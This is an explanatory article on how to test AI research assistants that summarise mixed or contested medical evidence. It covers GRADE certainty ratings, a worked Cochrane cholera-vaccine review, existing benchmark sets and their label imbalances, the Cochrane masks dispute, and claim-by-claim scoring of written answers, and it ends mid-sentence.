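# Testing how AI research assistants handle contested or mixed medical evidence

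## Mixed medical evidence and the assistants that summarise it

An AI research assistant is software that searches the medical literature, or takes a set of studies from its user, and writes a conclusion from them. Clinicians, researchers and patients type questions in ordinary language and get back a few paragraphs with references. On many medical questions, the cited studies reach different conclusions. A test on such questions has to establish whether the answer still shows how sure the experts are, the treatment's benefits and harms, and which patients the findings cover.

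The assistant with the best-documented use is OpenEvidence, an American web service for clinicians. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, describe it as a search aid that takes typed clinical questions, including details of a patient's case, and returns an answer with sources. On 15 October 2026 the medical journal JAMA published the first large study of who uses it and for what, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the period the study covers, 952,008 verified clinicians in the United States, including 556,200 physicians, asked it about 271 million questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

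The researchers used a language model to sort 38.8 million of the questions by purpose. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, 14.1% drug information and 13.9% diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the clinician's own field, where clinicians are least likely to notice a bad summary.

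Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company, as Jeannot (2026) notes in *OpenEvidence*. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study, which had federal funding, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. They measured use but did not check whether the answers were right. Jeannot adds that most published evaluations of such tools cover diagnosis and licensing-exam questions, so little is known about their reliability on treatment and dosing questions, which make up most of their real use.

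The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Nearly 40% said they used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024.

### How evidence comes to be mixed

Researchers usually write a medical question in PICO form, which specifies the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. "Do cholera vaccines work?" has no single answer until it is narrowed to a question such as "Among people living where cholera is common, do two doses of this vaccine, compared with a placebo, reduce cases over two years?" Once the questions are written this way, some studies that seemed to contradict each other turn out to have answered different questions.

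The strongest single study of a treatment is usually a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets the comparison. With enough participants, the two groups then differ, on average, only in the treatment. Researchers often express the result as a risk ratio, which is the share of people with the outcome in the treated group divided by the share in the comparison group. If 5 of 100 treated patients and 10 of 100 untreated patients have a heart attack, the risk ratio is 0.5, which means the treated patients had half the risk.

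With so few events, though, luck could easily have produced that figure. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 1.41, so the data are consistent with both a large benefit and some harm. (If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.) A trial ten times as large with the same proportions would give an interval from 0.36 to 0.69, which leaves little doubt about the direction of the effect.

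A systematic review collects all the research on one question by a set method and draws an overall conclusion. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically merges the results of several studies into one estimate. Merging helps when the studies are small. It helps less when they have a high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or conduct that push results away from the truth, because the merged estimate can be precise but still wrong. For instance, patients who know they got the new drug may report their symptoms more favourably, or the sickest patients may drop out of one group.

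Small and biased studies leave a question unsettled, but evidence can also be mixed when the studies are sound. Two good trials of the same treatment can find effects of quite different sizes. A treatment can also improve one outcome and worsen another. Aspirin, for example, lowers the risk of a first heart attack but raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a patient may reasonably care more about one than the other. A treatment may also help only some patients. In the British RECOVERY trial of 2020, the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 who were on oxygen or a ventilator, but showed no benefit among those who needed neither.

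When evidence is contested, experts have the same studies but disagree about what follows from them, because they weigh harms differently or trust different measures. American expert panels, for example, have for years given different advice on the age at which women should start having mammograms, though they draw on largely the same trials. Even a good deal of new data may not settle such a disagreement, though it might settle a question on which the evidence is only mixed. An assistant that averages the experts' positions produces one that nobody holds, so it needs to attribute each interpretation to the people who hold it. Experts sometimes also dispute what a systematic review means, which makes the review harder to use as a standard for scoring answers.

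### Rating how sure the experts are

Most review groups and guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence, meaning how sure they are that an estimated effect is close to the true effect. GRADE has four levels. *High* means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. *Moderate* means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. *Low* means their confidence is limited and the true effect may well be substantially different. *Very low* means the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

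Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without assigning treatments, normally starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating, by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one, on five grounds:

- risk of bias, the flaws in design or conduct described above;
- inconsistency, where the studies' results differ by more than chance and the known differences between them can explain;
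- indirectness, a mismatch between the people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes studied and those in the question;
- imprecision, where there are few participants or events and the confidence interval is wide enough to cover quite different decisions;
- publication bias, where there is reason to suspect that studies with unwelcome results never reached print.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

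Two features of GRADE cause errors in summaries. First, the rating describes confidence in the estimate, not the size of the effect, so a modest benefit can have high certainty and a large one very low certainty. Second, reviewers rate each outcome separately, across all the relevant studies. One review may contain high-certainty evidence that a drug reduces strokes and very low-certainty evidence about its effect on memory. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that OpenEvidence added a feature in July 2026 that uses GRADE to grade the quality of its sources in real time. A grade on a single source is useful, but it cannot replace a rating of all the evidence on an outcome, partly because reviewers can detect inconsistency only by comparing studies.

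### One review, read closely

A review of oral cholera vaccines (catalogue number CD014573) from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, is a good worked example. The reviewers found five randomised trials with 462,754 participants. The trials of the Dukoral vaccine took place in Peru, and the trials of the Shanchol vaccine took place in India and Bangladesh. Vaccine reviewers often convert the risk ratio into effectiveness, which is (1 − risk ratio) × 100%, so a risk ratio of 0.24 means 76% fewer cases.

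| Vaccine and doses | Outcome and follow-up | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Effectiveness | Trials; participants | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dukoral, two doses | Cases, two years (general population) or five months (adult men) | 0.24 (0.08–0.65) | 76% | 2; 16,423 | High |
| Shanchol, two doses | Cases, one year | 0.63 (0.47–0.85) | 37% | 2; 241,631 | High |
| Shanchol, two doses | Cases, two years | 0.36 (0.16–0.81) | 64% | 2; 168,540 | Moderate |
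| Shanchol, two doses | Cases, five years | 0.20 (0.15–0.26) | 80% | 1; 54,519 | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Cases, six months | 0.60 (0.47–0.77) | 40% | 1; 204,700 | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Cases, two years | 0.61 (0.53–0.70) | 39% | 1; 204,700 | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Severe dehydrating cholera, six months | 0.37 (0.28–0.50) | 63% | 1; 204,700 | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Severe dehydrating cholera, two years | 0.50 (0.42–0.60) | 50% | 1; 204,700 | High |

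The effectiveness of the oral cholera vaccines in this table ranges from 37% to 80%, depending on the vaccine, the number of doses, the outcome and the length of follow-up. "Oral cholera vaccines are safe and effective" would be a fair headline, but as a summary it would leave out this variation. Effectiveness for two doses of Shanchol is 37% at one year and 80% at five years, but this does not show that protection grows with time, because the one-year figure pools two trials and the five-year figure comes from a single, much smaller population.

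One rating was only moderate, most likely because the trial results were inconsistent. At two years, the Indian trial found a risk ratio of 0.24 (interval 0.19 to 0.30) and the Bangladeshi trial 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74). Both results favour the vaccine, but the intervals do not overlap. I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, is 95%. A summary that gave "64% effective" without the rating or the range would present a figure between two conflicting results as settled.

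The reviewers found no differences in reported adverse events between the vaccine groups and the comparison groups. Their abstract gives no risk ratio or certainty rating for this finding, and their conclusion makes the broader statement that the vaccines are "safe and well-tolerated". Trials can find no difference in common side effects and still be too small to detect a rare one. An assistant that applies the high-certainty ratings for preventing cholera to the safety finding makes a claim the review's abstract does not support.

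The trials took place in three countries, and one of the Dukoral results concerns adult men followed for five months. A doctor advising a European traveller, or a health ministry planning for an outbreak in East Africa, has to decide how far results from Peru or Bangladesh apply. The reviewers made a similar judgement about Euvichol, a vaccine of the same type as Shanchol. They found no trials of Euvichol but judged it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results to it because the two vaccines provoke comparable antibody responses. This inference is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the reviewers had no count of cholera cases among people who received Euvichol. A faithful summary reports the inference together with its basis.

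So a usable answer about Shanchol might read: in trials in India and Bangladesh, two doses probably reduced cholera cases over two years, by about 64% on average, though the two trials differed widely on how much; the reviewers saw no difference in reported side effects. It is several times as long as the headline version and still fits in one sentence. It has the certainty, the benefit and the harm as separate statements, and the places where the finding was made. (The "probably" does some work there too, since GRADE's users have agreed wording for each level.)

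### From question to answer

Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* explains that most systems that answer clinical questions rely on retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a database of medical literature, retrieves the articles that seem most relevant, and has a language model write an answer from them. A model working alone would answer from patterns it learned in training. To do what a systematic reviewer does, an assistant has to search, select, appraise, combine and write. Information can be lost at any of these steps, and the reader usually cannot tell which. For example, an answer that omits the Bangladeshi trial looks the same whether the search missed the trial or the model left it out when writing.

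Literature searches favour whichever view has the most papers. Sensible Medicine gives the example of stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, for people with stable angina (chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion). The COURAGE trial of 2007 found that adding stents to drug treatment did not reduce deaths or heart attacks, and the later ISCHEMIA trial strengthened that conclusion. In the years just after COURAGE, a tool that searched for evidence would have turned up more papers for stenting than against it, because older papers outnumbered the best evidence in the database.

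An assistant's answer can be accurate but unrepresentative because of the studies it selects. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, asked three models to name three key trials of a class of immunotherapy drugs as first treatment for advanced lung cancer, and ran the same prompt five times on each. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the trial KEYNOTE-024 every time, while DeepSeek-R1 named it in three runs. Other trials varied between runs: KEYNOTE-042 appeared in two of ChatGPT's five and CheckMate 9LA in two of Gemini's. Yet almost every fact the evaluators checked was right (24 of 24 for ChatGPT, 51 of 53 for DeepSeek and 30 of 30 for Gemini). These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no search tool, so the exact frequencies mean little for current assistants. But checking facts one by one would never have caught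 the variation, and this is also true for newer systems.

To appraise a study, an assistant needs to know how the researchers concealed the random assignment, how many people dropped out, and whether the researchers changed the main outcome. These details tend to be in the methods section and the supplements, so an assistant with access only to abstracts will often have no basis for judging risk of bias. It may also miss harms and limits on who could enter the trial, which abstracts tend to treat briefly.

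The method used to combine studies affects how certain the result looks. A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that all the trials estimate one true effect, and weights each trial by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of its result. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ between trials and weights each by 1/(SE² + τ²), where τ² measures how much the effects vary. For the two Shanchol trials at two years, the logarithms of the risk ratios are −1.43 (SE 0.11) and −0.60 (SE 0.15), and τ² is 0.33. The Cochrane reviewers used random effects and got a risk ratio of 0.36, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.81. The fixed-effect formula gives 0.32, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.38. These intervals correspond to effectiveness of 19% to 84% with random effects and 62% to 73% with a fixed effect. The fixed-effect result looks far more certain because the method assumes that the true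 effect is the same in both trials. Qi and Pan specified a fixed-effect analysis when they gave their models five full trial reports to combine, and they found errors in how the models extracted and processed the numbers. Most users don't specify a method, so the assistant chooses one, if it calculates anything at all.

When an assistant writes its summary, it shortens whatever evidence remains from the earlier steps. Conclusions are the easiest part of a paper to reuse, but they often already omit the qualifications. The cholera review's conclusion mentions two doses of Shanchol only at five years, and gives neither the size of the effect nor its certainty. An assistant that paraphrased it faithfully would leave out the 37% at one year and the disagreement at two years. If it also left out the follow-up periods and the name of the vaccine, it would be overgeneralising, which means stating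 a finding more broadly than the study or review did.

References help only readers who check them. According to Jeannot, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn in the editorial accompanying JAMA's usage study that a citation does not guarantee that the source has been interpreted correctly or applies to the patient in question. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* therefore advises physicians to choose tools that cite their sources and then to evaluate those sources themselves. For the cholera question, that means opening the review and reading past its conclusion.

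## Choosing the questions and the reference answers

A systematic review can contain dozens of findings, and a test needs questions whose answers people can check. The test's designers have to choose which findings to ask about and how to record the experts' conclusions, and both choices affect an assistant's score.

### Turning a review into test items

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, describe this work in the most detail. They built MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Three annotators read the "Main results" part of each abstract and picked out the statements that compared a treatment with a control. They rewrote each statement as a question in a standard form: is the outcome higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with the other? Each question then got one of five labels:

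- *higher* or *lower*, if the reviewers stated a difference, either flatly ("reduces") or with a qualification ("may reduce");
- *no difference*, if they wrote that there was no difference or no significant difference;
- *uncertain effect*, if they analysed the data but were too unsure of the result to judge;
- *insufficient data*, if they wrote that no study had enough data to analyse.

The annotators also recorded the GRADE certainty, where the reviewers gave one, and listed the studies behind each finding. They then checked that a reader who had only those studies could reach the answer. A question stayed in the set only if the studies with usable numbers together made up at least 75% of the weight in the meta-analysis. Each question took about 20 minutes to make.

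These rules keep the answers checkable, but they exclude much of the most contested evidence. Polzak and colleagues left out any review with more than 12 references. The cholera review just qualifies, because its five trials appeared in 12 articles, but a review of 78 trials would not. The annotators also dropped statements in which the reviewers reported a difference and then said they were very uncertain about it. These statements are hard to label, but they are the ones an assistant is most likely to make sound too certain. A test of how assistants handle uncertainty should keep them and give them a reference answer in prose.

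Questions based on highly cited reviews tend to be easier. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 questions based on Cochrane reviews, without giving it any sources. GPT-5 answered 79.1% correctly for the most cited reviews and 59.1% for the least cited. A test that uses only highly cited reviews will therefore overstate how well an assistant does on obscure topics, at least when the assistant answers from memory.

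### One cholera finding in both forms

For example, the two-year result for Shanchol would become this question in the MedEvidence format: "Is the number of cholera cases over two years higher, lower or the same when comparing two doses of Shanchol to placebo?" The reference answer is *lower*. The Indian and Bangladeshi trials have 50.8% and 49.2% of the weight, so the question qualifies under the 75% rule only if both trial reports give usable numbers.

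For a prose answer, the test's author needs the full review by Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues (2024), *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*. It could read:

> In parts of India and Bangladesh where cholera is common, two doses of Shanchol probably reduce cases over two years (risk ratio 0.36, 95% interval 0.16 to 0.81; two trials; moderate certainty). The reduction was 76% in one trial and 45% in the other. In the Indian trial, 13 vaccinated people and 11 in the comparison group had serious adverse events after the first dose, and 11 and 16 after the second. Neither trial reported severe dehydrating cholera separately.

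An assistant might answer that Shanchol "has been proven to prevent almost all cholera". This answer is correct if scored by label, because the direction is right. Comparing it with the prose reference answer shows that it overstates the size and certainty of the effect and omits the harms. All eight effectiveness results in the cholera review would get the label *lower*, although they range from 37% to 80%. Overstating certainty does not affect the score, because "may reduce" and "reduces" get the same label.

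Labels are still useful because a computer can score thousands of them by exact match, without a judge, and they reliably show when an assistant gets the direction wrong or reports an effect nobody has measured. Prose answers are much harder to score, and measuring their similarity to a reference answer doesn't solve the problem. *MedREQAL* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024) compared six models' written answers with Cochrane reviewers' conclusions. ChatDoctor, a model trained on conversations between patients and doctors, chose the right label least often (22.1%), but its prose had the highest score for similarity in meaning.

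A prose answer can also reproduce the review's own errors. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues describe the comparison in both Shanchol trials as a placebo, but the comparison group in Bangladesh received neither vaccine nor placebo. They also report 80% effectiveness at five years from the Indian trial. Kanungo, Desai and colleagues, who later gave more doses to people from that trial, put the vaccine's cumulative protection over five years at 65% in *An Open Label Non-inferiority Trial Assessing Vibriocidal Response* (2015). The two figures may cover different periods. Whoever writes the reference answer should check such numbers against the trial reports, because otherwise an assistant that has read the trial could lose marks for a correct answer.

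### Three answers that can all sound like "no"

*No difference*, *uncertain effect* and *insufficient data* all mean that the reviewers did not find a clear benefit, but they lead to different decisions. If good trials show that a drug makes no difference, doctors can stop prescribing it. If its effect is uncertain, a larger trial may be worthwhile, and a patient with few alternatives might reasonably try the drug in the meantime. If nobody has studied the drug, there is no result to interpret.

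The confidence interval often separates the first two. A risk ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.95 to 1.05 rules out any large effect, whereas the same ratio with an interval from 0.50 to 2.00 is consistent with halving or doubling the risk. Both results are "not statistically significant". This is a weakness in the MedEvidence rule, which turns the words "no significant difference" into the label *no difference*. The small heart-attack trial in the previous section would get that label, although its interval includes a very large benefit. A safer rule is to decide in advance what size of effect would matter, say 20% in either direction, and to use *no difference* only when the interval excludes effects that large.

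The safety finding in the cholera review would fail that check. The reviewers found no differences in adverse events, so the MedEvidence label would be *no difference*. But if the groups in the Indian trial were about the same size, 13 serious events in one group and 11 in the other give a risk ratio of about 1.2, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.6. The review also supplies items for *insufficient data*, because the reviewers found no trials of Euvichol and neither two-dose Shanchol trial reported severe cholera.

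Models also mix up these answers. In the MedREQAL dataset, "refuted" means that reliable studies found no effect. The models that Vladika and colleagues tested often confused this label with "not enough information". Both kinds of conclusion contain negative wording. Polzak and colleagues saw the same confusion between *no difference* and *uncertain effect*.

Badly built items can also hide the problem. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) points out that SciFact, a widely used set of scientific claims with evidence from research papers, leaves the evidence field empty for every claim labeled "not enough information". A model can learn to give that label whenever the field is blank, without judging any evidence. In HealthVer, a similar set of health claims, the model gets real but inconclusive evidence. For their *insufficient data* questions, Polzak and colleagues supplied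 related studies, such as trials that compared the right treatments but did not measure the outcome in question, so the model has to notice what is missing.

### How many items of each kind

Suppose assistant A never expresses doubt. It gets 95% of the questions about clear effects right and none of the questions whose answer is *uncertain effect* or *insufficient data*. Assistant B is more cautious, and gets 70% of the second kind right but only 85% of the first, because it sometimes hedges when it shouldn't.

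| Test of 100 questions | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 clear effects, 10 doubtful | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| 50 clear effects, 50 doubtful | 47.5% | 77.5% |

With these figures, A scores higher whenever clear effects make up more than 87.5% of the test. A developer who tuned a product to do well on the first test would train it not to express doubt.

In two published question sets, one answer is so common that a program that always gives it can outscore some of the models tested. Of the 8,530 scored Cochrane questions in Wang and Chen's set, 5,167 have the answer "yes", 2,309 "no" and 1,054 "no evidence". Always answering "yes" would score 60.6%, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 60.3% and not far below the 67.8% of GPT-5, the larger of the two models tested. A model that never answered "no evidence" could still reach 87.6%. In MedREQAL, 2,057 of 2,786 questions have the answer "not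 enough information". Always giving that answer would score 73.8%, well above the 62.0% of Mixtral, the best of the six models tested. GPT-4 scored only 41.3%, mainly because it labelled 1,835 claims "supported" when only 543 were.

One remedy is to report the share of correct answers for each label and then average the shares, so that every label counts equally. A program that always gives the same answer then scores only 33% on a three-label test. GPT-5 got 76% of Wang and Chen's "yes" questions right, 65% of the "no" questions and 37% of the "no evidence" questions, an average of 59%. The separate figures are more useful than the average because they show how low the score was on the "no evidence" questions.

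Measuring accuracy separately for each label requires enough questions with that label. If an assistant gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 questions and 10 points with 100. Writing 100 questions for each of the five labels would take about 170 hours at the pace of the MedEvidence annotators. Questions with uncertain answers should not be hard to find, because Cochrane reviewers often conclude that the evidence is too weak to support a firm answer.

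### The question sets in use

Besides MedEvidence, researchers have used four main sources of questions on mixed evidence, including HealthFC and ConflictingQA. *HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023) collects health claims from Medizin Transparent, a fact-checking website run by Cochrane's Austrian branch. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduces ConflictingQA, which pairs each question with web pages that argue for opposite answers.

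| Set | Size | Origin of the answers | "Not enough evidence" | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedREQAL, by Vladika and colleagues | 2,786 questions | GPT-3.5 labelled Cochrane reviewers' conclusions | 74% | Supplies no studies, so it tests memory; about 8% of labels are wrong |
| HealthFC, by Vladika and colleagues | 750 claims | Medical experts at the fact-checking site | 56% | Supplies one finished article per claim; stops at the end of 2022 |
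| ConflictingQA, by Wan and colleagues | 238 questions | None | No such answer | Allows only "yes" or "no"; many questions are not medical |
| Cochrane and guideline set, by Wang and Chen | 8,533 review abstracts, 2,581 heart guideline recommendations, 289 other guideline documents | GPT-4o labelled the source texts | 12% of the Cochrane questions | Mostly "yes" answers; 14% of checked items were not fully consistent with the source |

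The gap between 74% and 12% is striking because both figures come from Cochrane reviews. The sets cover different years, but how the researchers wrote the questions probably matters more. For MedREQAL, GPT-3.5 turned each review's stated objective into a question, whether or not the reviewers answered it. Wang and Chen gave GPT-4o the whole abstract and asked for a clinically relevant question with its answer, which made it easy to pick a finding with a clear result. Neither percentage reliably measures how uncertain medicine is.

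Using a language model to write the reference answers also makes scores less reliable. Vladika and colleagues checked 100 MedREQAL labels and found 92 correct. The most common mistake was to label a negative finding with weak evidence as "not enough information", and a test of mixed evidence has to measure whether assistants can make that distinction. In their own sample of 100, Wang and Chen judged 86 items fully consistent with the source and 6 partly correct. A perfect assistant would therefore lose marks on both sets, and a difference of two or three points between good assistants means little.

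HealthFC has expert answers and rates the strength of the evidence behind its "supported" and "refuted" verdicts. But it gives the same label to claims that nobody has studied and claims with only poor studies. The model also reads an article in which experts have already weighed the studies, so the task is closer to reading comprehension than to appraising evidence. Some later users removed the uncertain claims. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) kept only the 327 claims with a clear verdict, which makes sense for testing fact-checking but leaves no way to test how a model handles uncertainty.

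ConflictingQA can show what influences a model's answer, but not whether the answer is right. Wan and colleagues gave models from 2023, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, one paragraph for each side of a question and recorded which side each model took. A paragraph's relevance to the question mattered a good deal, while scientific references made little difference. The models had to choose "yes" or "no", so they could not answer that the evidence conflicts. The same design would suit contested medical questions well if it added that third option and an expert's account of each dispute.

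### What counts as correct when experts disagree

In January 2023, Cochrane published an update of *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, a review of 78 trials. Six trials with 13,919 participants compared medical masks with no masks in the community and counted laboratory-confirmed influenza or COVID-19. The risk ratio was 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.42. The reviewers wrote that wearing masks "probably makes little or no difference" to this outcome, and rated the evidence as moderate certainty. They also wrote in their conclusions that "there is uncertainty about the effects of face masks".

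Under the MedEvidence rules, the sentence in the results gets the label *no difference*, and the one in the conclusions gets *uncertain effect*. The public summary, Cochrane's *Do physical measures such as hand-washing or wearing masks stop or slow*, has the same problem. It first says the reviewers are uncertain whether masks help, and later says masks probably make little or no difference to confirmed infections.

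Many commentators took the review as proof that masks don't work, and its lead author, Tom Jefferson, told an interviewer there was no evidence that they made any difference. Karla Soares-Weiser, the editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, responded in Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023) that this reading was "inaccurate and misleading" and that the results were inconclusive. She added that the trials had tested efforts to promote mask-wearing, and could not show whether masks protect the people who wear them. In the most heavily weighted trial, 42.3% of the mask group wore masks, compared with 13.3% of the control group.

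Suppose masks halved the risk for everyone who wore one and did nothing for anyone else. In a trial where 42.3% of the intervention group and 13.3% of the control group wore masks, the risk ratio would be (1 − 0.423 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.133 × 0.5), or about 0.84, which is well inside the review's interval. So the trials may be useful for judging a campaign to promote masks without ruling out a large benefit for people who wear them. Part of the dispute disappears once the question specifies whether it is about promoting masks or wearing them.

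*Cochrane U-turn on masks*, a post on Jefferson's newsletter Trust the Evidence, accused Soares-Weiser of undermining the review under outside pressure. Cochrane had at first sought changes to the abstract and summary, but in June 2024 it announced that it no longer did. Both wordings therefore remain in the review, and whoever writes a test question has to choose an answer without a ruling to rely on.

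Taking the reference answer from a single review takes the least work, and anyone can trace the answer to its source. This works for most questions, but for masks the reference answer would depend on which sentence the annotator copied, and an assistant could be marked wrong for agreeing with the editor-in-chief.

Comparing several reviews would flag such questions before they entered the test. For example, HealthFC includes a question on masks and COVID-19. Its evidence text, reprinted in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), states that masks can slow the spread of the virus, so even two groups within Cochrane described the evidence quite differently. Comparing reviews is less useful for choosing the reference answer. Reviews often rely on the same trials, so three that agree are not three independent confirmations, and a majority vote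 hides the dispute when they disagree.

A panel of experts can read the trials, notice that a question is ambiguous and correct a review's wording, but panels are slow and expensive, and the result depends on who sits on them. A panel led by Jefferson would probably write a different answer about masks from one led by Soares-Weiser. Even simple judgements vary. The two HealthFC annotators already knew each verdict and only had to pick the sentences that justified it, yet their agreement score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If a panel votes on answers, it should publish how the votes were split as well as the winning answer.

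The remaining option is a key that gives credit for an accurate account of the disagreement. For masks, an answer could earn a mark for each of these points:

- the trials found no clear reduction in confirmed infections, but the interval allows a substantial effect in either direction;
- many people in the mask groups did not wear masks, so the trials reveal little about the effect of wearing one;
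- Jefferson reads the result as no evidence of a difference, while Soares-Weiser calls it inconclusive.

An answer would lose marks for stating that the mask trials proved masks useless or proved that they work. It would get no marks for saying that experts disagree without explaining what they disagree about.

This is the best option for contested questions, because it rewards assistants for reporting what a careful reader would want to know. However, an assistant could learn to present every question as a controversy, so the test also needs settled questions, with a penalty for inventing a dispute. It would be sensible to use one carefully checked review for most questions, compare it with other reviews to find the disputes, and have a panel with members from each side write the reference answers for the disputed questions.

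### When a review goes out of date

Reference answers can also go out of date. Vladika and colleagues give an example from MedREQAL in which a 2016 review found too little evidence to answer its question, but the 2023 update included enough new studies to give a positive answer. A model that reproduced the 2016 answer would now be wrong, even though that answer was correct for years.

A review's age should be counted from its literature search. The cholera review came out in January 2024, but its last search for trials was on 7 February 2023, almost four years ago. Since then, *Protection from killed whole-cell cholera vaccines* (Xu, Tiffany and colleagues, 2025) has pooled a somewhat different set of trials, with a search up to March 2024. It put the efficacy of two doses at 55% twelve months after vaccination and 44% after 48 months, whereas the Cochrane figures were 37% at one year and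 80% at five years. It also found that children under five got about half as much protection as older people.

The label for both reviews is *lower*, so a label-based item would not need to change, but the prose answer would. If an assistant cited Xu and colleagues and explained that protection fades, it would contradict the Cochrane figures, and a scorer using the older reference could mark it wrong for having found newer evidence. The question is also dated, since the manufacturer stopped making Shanchol in 2023 and health agencies now use its successors.

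Test authors can deal with most of this by recording the search date with each reference answer and looking for newer reviews and large trials before every round of testing. When an assistant contradicts the reference answer and cites a later study, an expert should read that study before anyone takes off marks. In a fixed-source test, test authors can ask what the supplied studies show, so the reference answer changes only if someone finds a mistake in it.

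## Scoring a written answer claim by claim

Testers usually score a prose answer by splitting both it and the reference into atomic claims, each carrying a single piece of information, and checking them one at a time. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in detail. Its test set, SciConBench, pairs more than 9,000 questions with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews.

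### Splitting the text

The text goes through six steps before anyone scores it:

1. Software divides it into sentences and drops greetings and other filler.
2. A language model splits each sentence into atomic claims.
3. The model makes each claim self-contained by replacing words such as "it" or "this vaccine" with names.
4. A smaller model looks for claims that still lack a comparison or a condition and adds it from the paragraph. "Cases fell by 64%" becomes "Two doses of Shanchol reduced cholera cases by 64% over two years, compared with placebo or no vaccine".
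5. The smaller model removes claims that are irrelevant to the question. The reference skips this step, because experts wrote it to answer the question.
6. The smaller model removes claims that repeat another claim from the same sentence.

Steps 3 and 4 are necessary because the scorer judges each claim alone, and a claim like "cases fell by 64%" is true for one vaccine and period but false for others.

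Two doctors checked 469 claims that a model had split out of 200 sentences and found 96.4% of the claims faithful to the original sentence. Some of the errors matter a lot for mixed evidence. One answer said that "some studies" had noted less chemotherapy toxicity with melatonin, and the model turned this into a general association. Another claim kept the "modestly higher" risk of lymphoma but left out the hazard ratio of 2.64 and its interval of 0.93 to 7.51. Scorers should see the original sentence next to each claim so that they don't blame the assistant for an overstatement that the model introduced when splitting the sentence.

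Splitting also determines how much each point counts. A list of nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea yields three claims, while a warning about death yields one. If an assistant is asked how well a vaccine works and adds bad advice about treating cholera, the relevance filter may delete that advice before anyone scores it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) warns that errors often pass through parts of a pipeline that nobody audits as judges, so testers should read a sample of the deleted claims.

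### Precision, recall and F1

Each claim in the answer gets one of three labels. It is *supported* if the review states or directly implies it, *contradicted* if it conflicts with the review, and *not supported* if neither applies. Jung and colleagues told their doctors to count overstatement and overgeneralisation as contradictions, but the abridged prompt they print for their model judge (the language model that does most of the scoring) lists only opposite or incompatible claims as contradictions. Anyone reusing the method to test expressed certainty should give people and models the same rule.

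Factual precision combines the supported and contradicted shares:

precision = (supported ÷ all claims in the answer) × (1 − contradicted ÷ all claims in the answer)

A contradicted claim costs more than an unsupported one, because it lowers both factors. Factual recall is simpler:

recall = reference claims the answer covers ÷ all reference claims

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower figure, so an answer with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

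Jung and colleagues measure precision against the review but take the recall claims only from its "Authors' conclusions". That would work badly for the cholera review, whose conclusion omits the effect size and the certainty. The prose reference answer from the previous section is a better basis, and it splits into eight claims:

1. Two doses of Shanchol probably reduce cholera cases over two years.
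2. The risk ratio is 0.36, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.81.
3. The certainty of this evidence is moderate.
4. The two trials took place in parts of India and Bangladesh where cholera is common.
5. The reduction was 76% in one trial and 45% in the other.
6. After the first dose in the Indian trial, 13 vaccinated people and 11 in the comparison group had serious adverse events.
7. After the second dose, the numbers were 11 and 16.
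8. Neither trial reported severe dehydrating cholera separately.

Suppose an assistant's answer contains ten claims. Six are supported: the first four above, plus the statements that Shanchol is an oral vaccine and that one dose reduced cases by 40% over six months. One claim is contradicted and three are not supported. Precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, recall is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50, and F1 is 0.52.

Here are two invented answers that share those six supported claims and differ in the other four:

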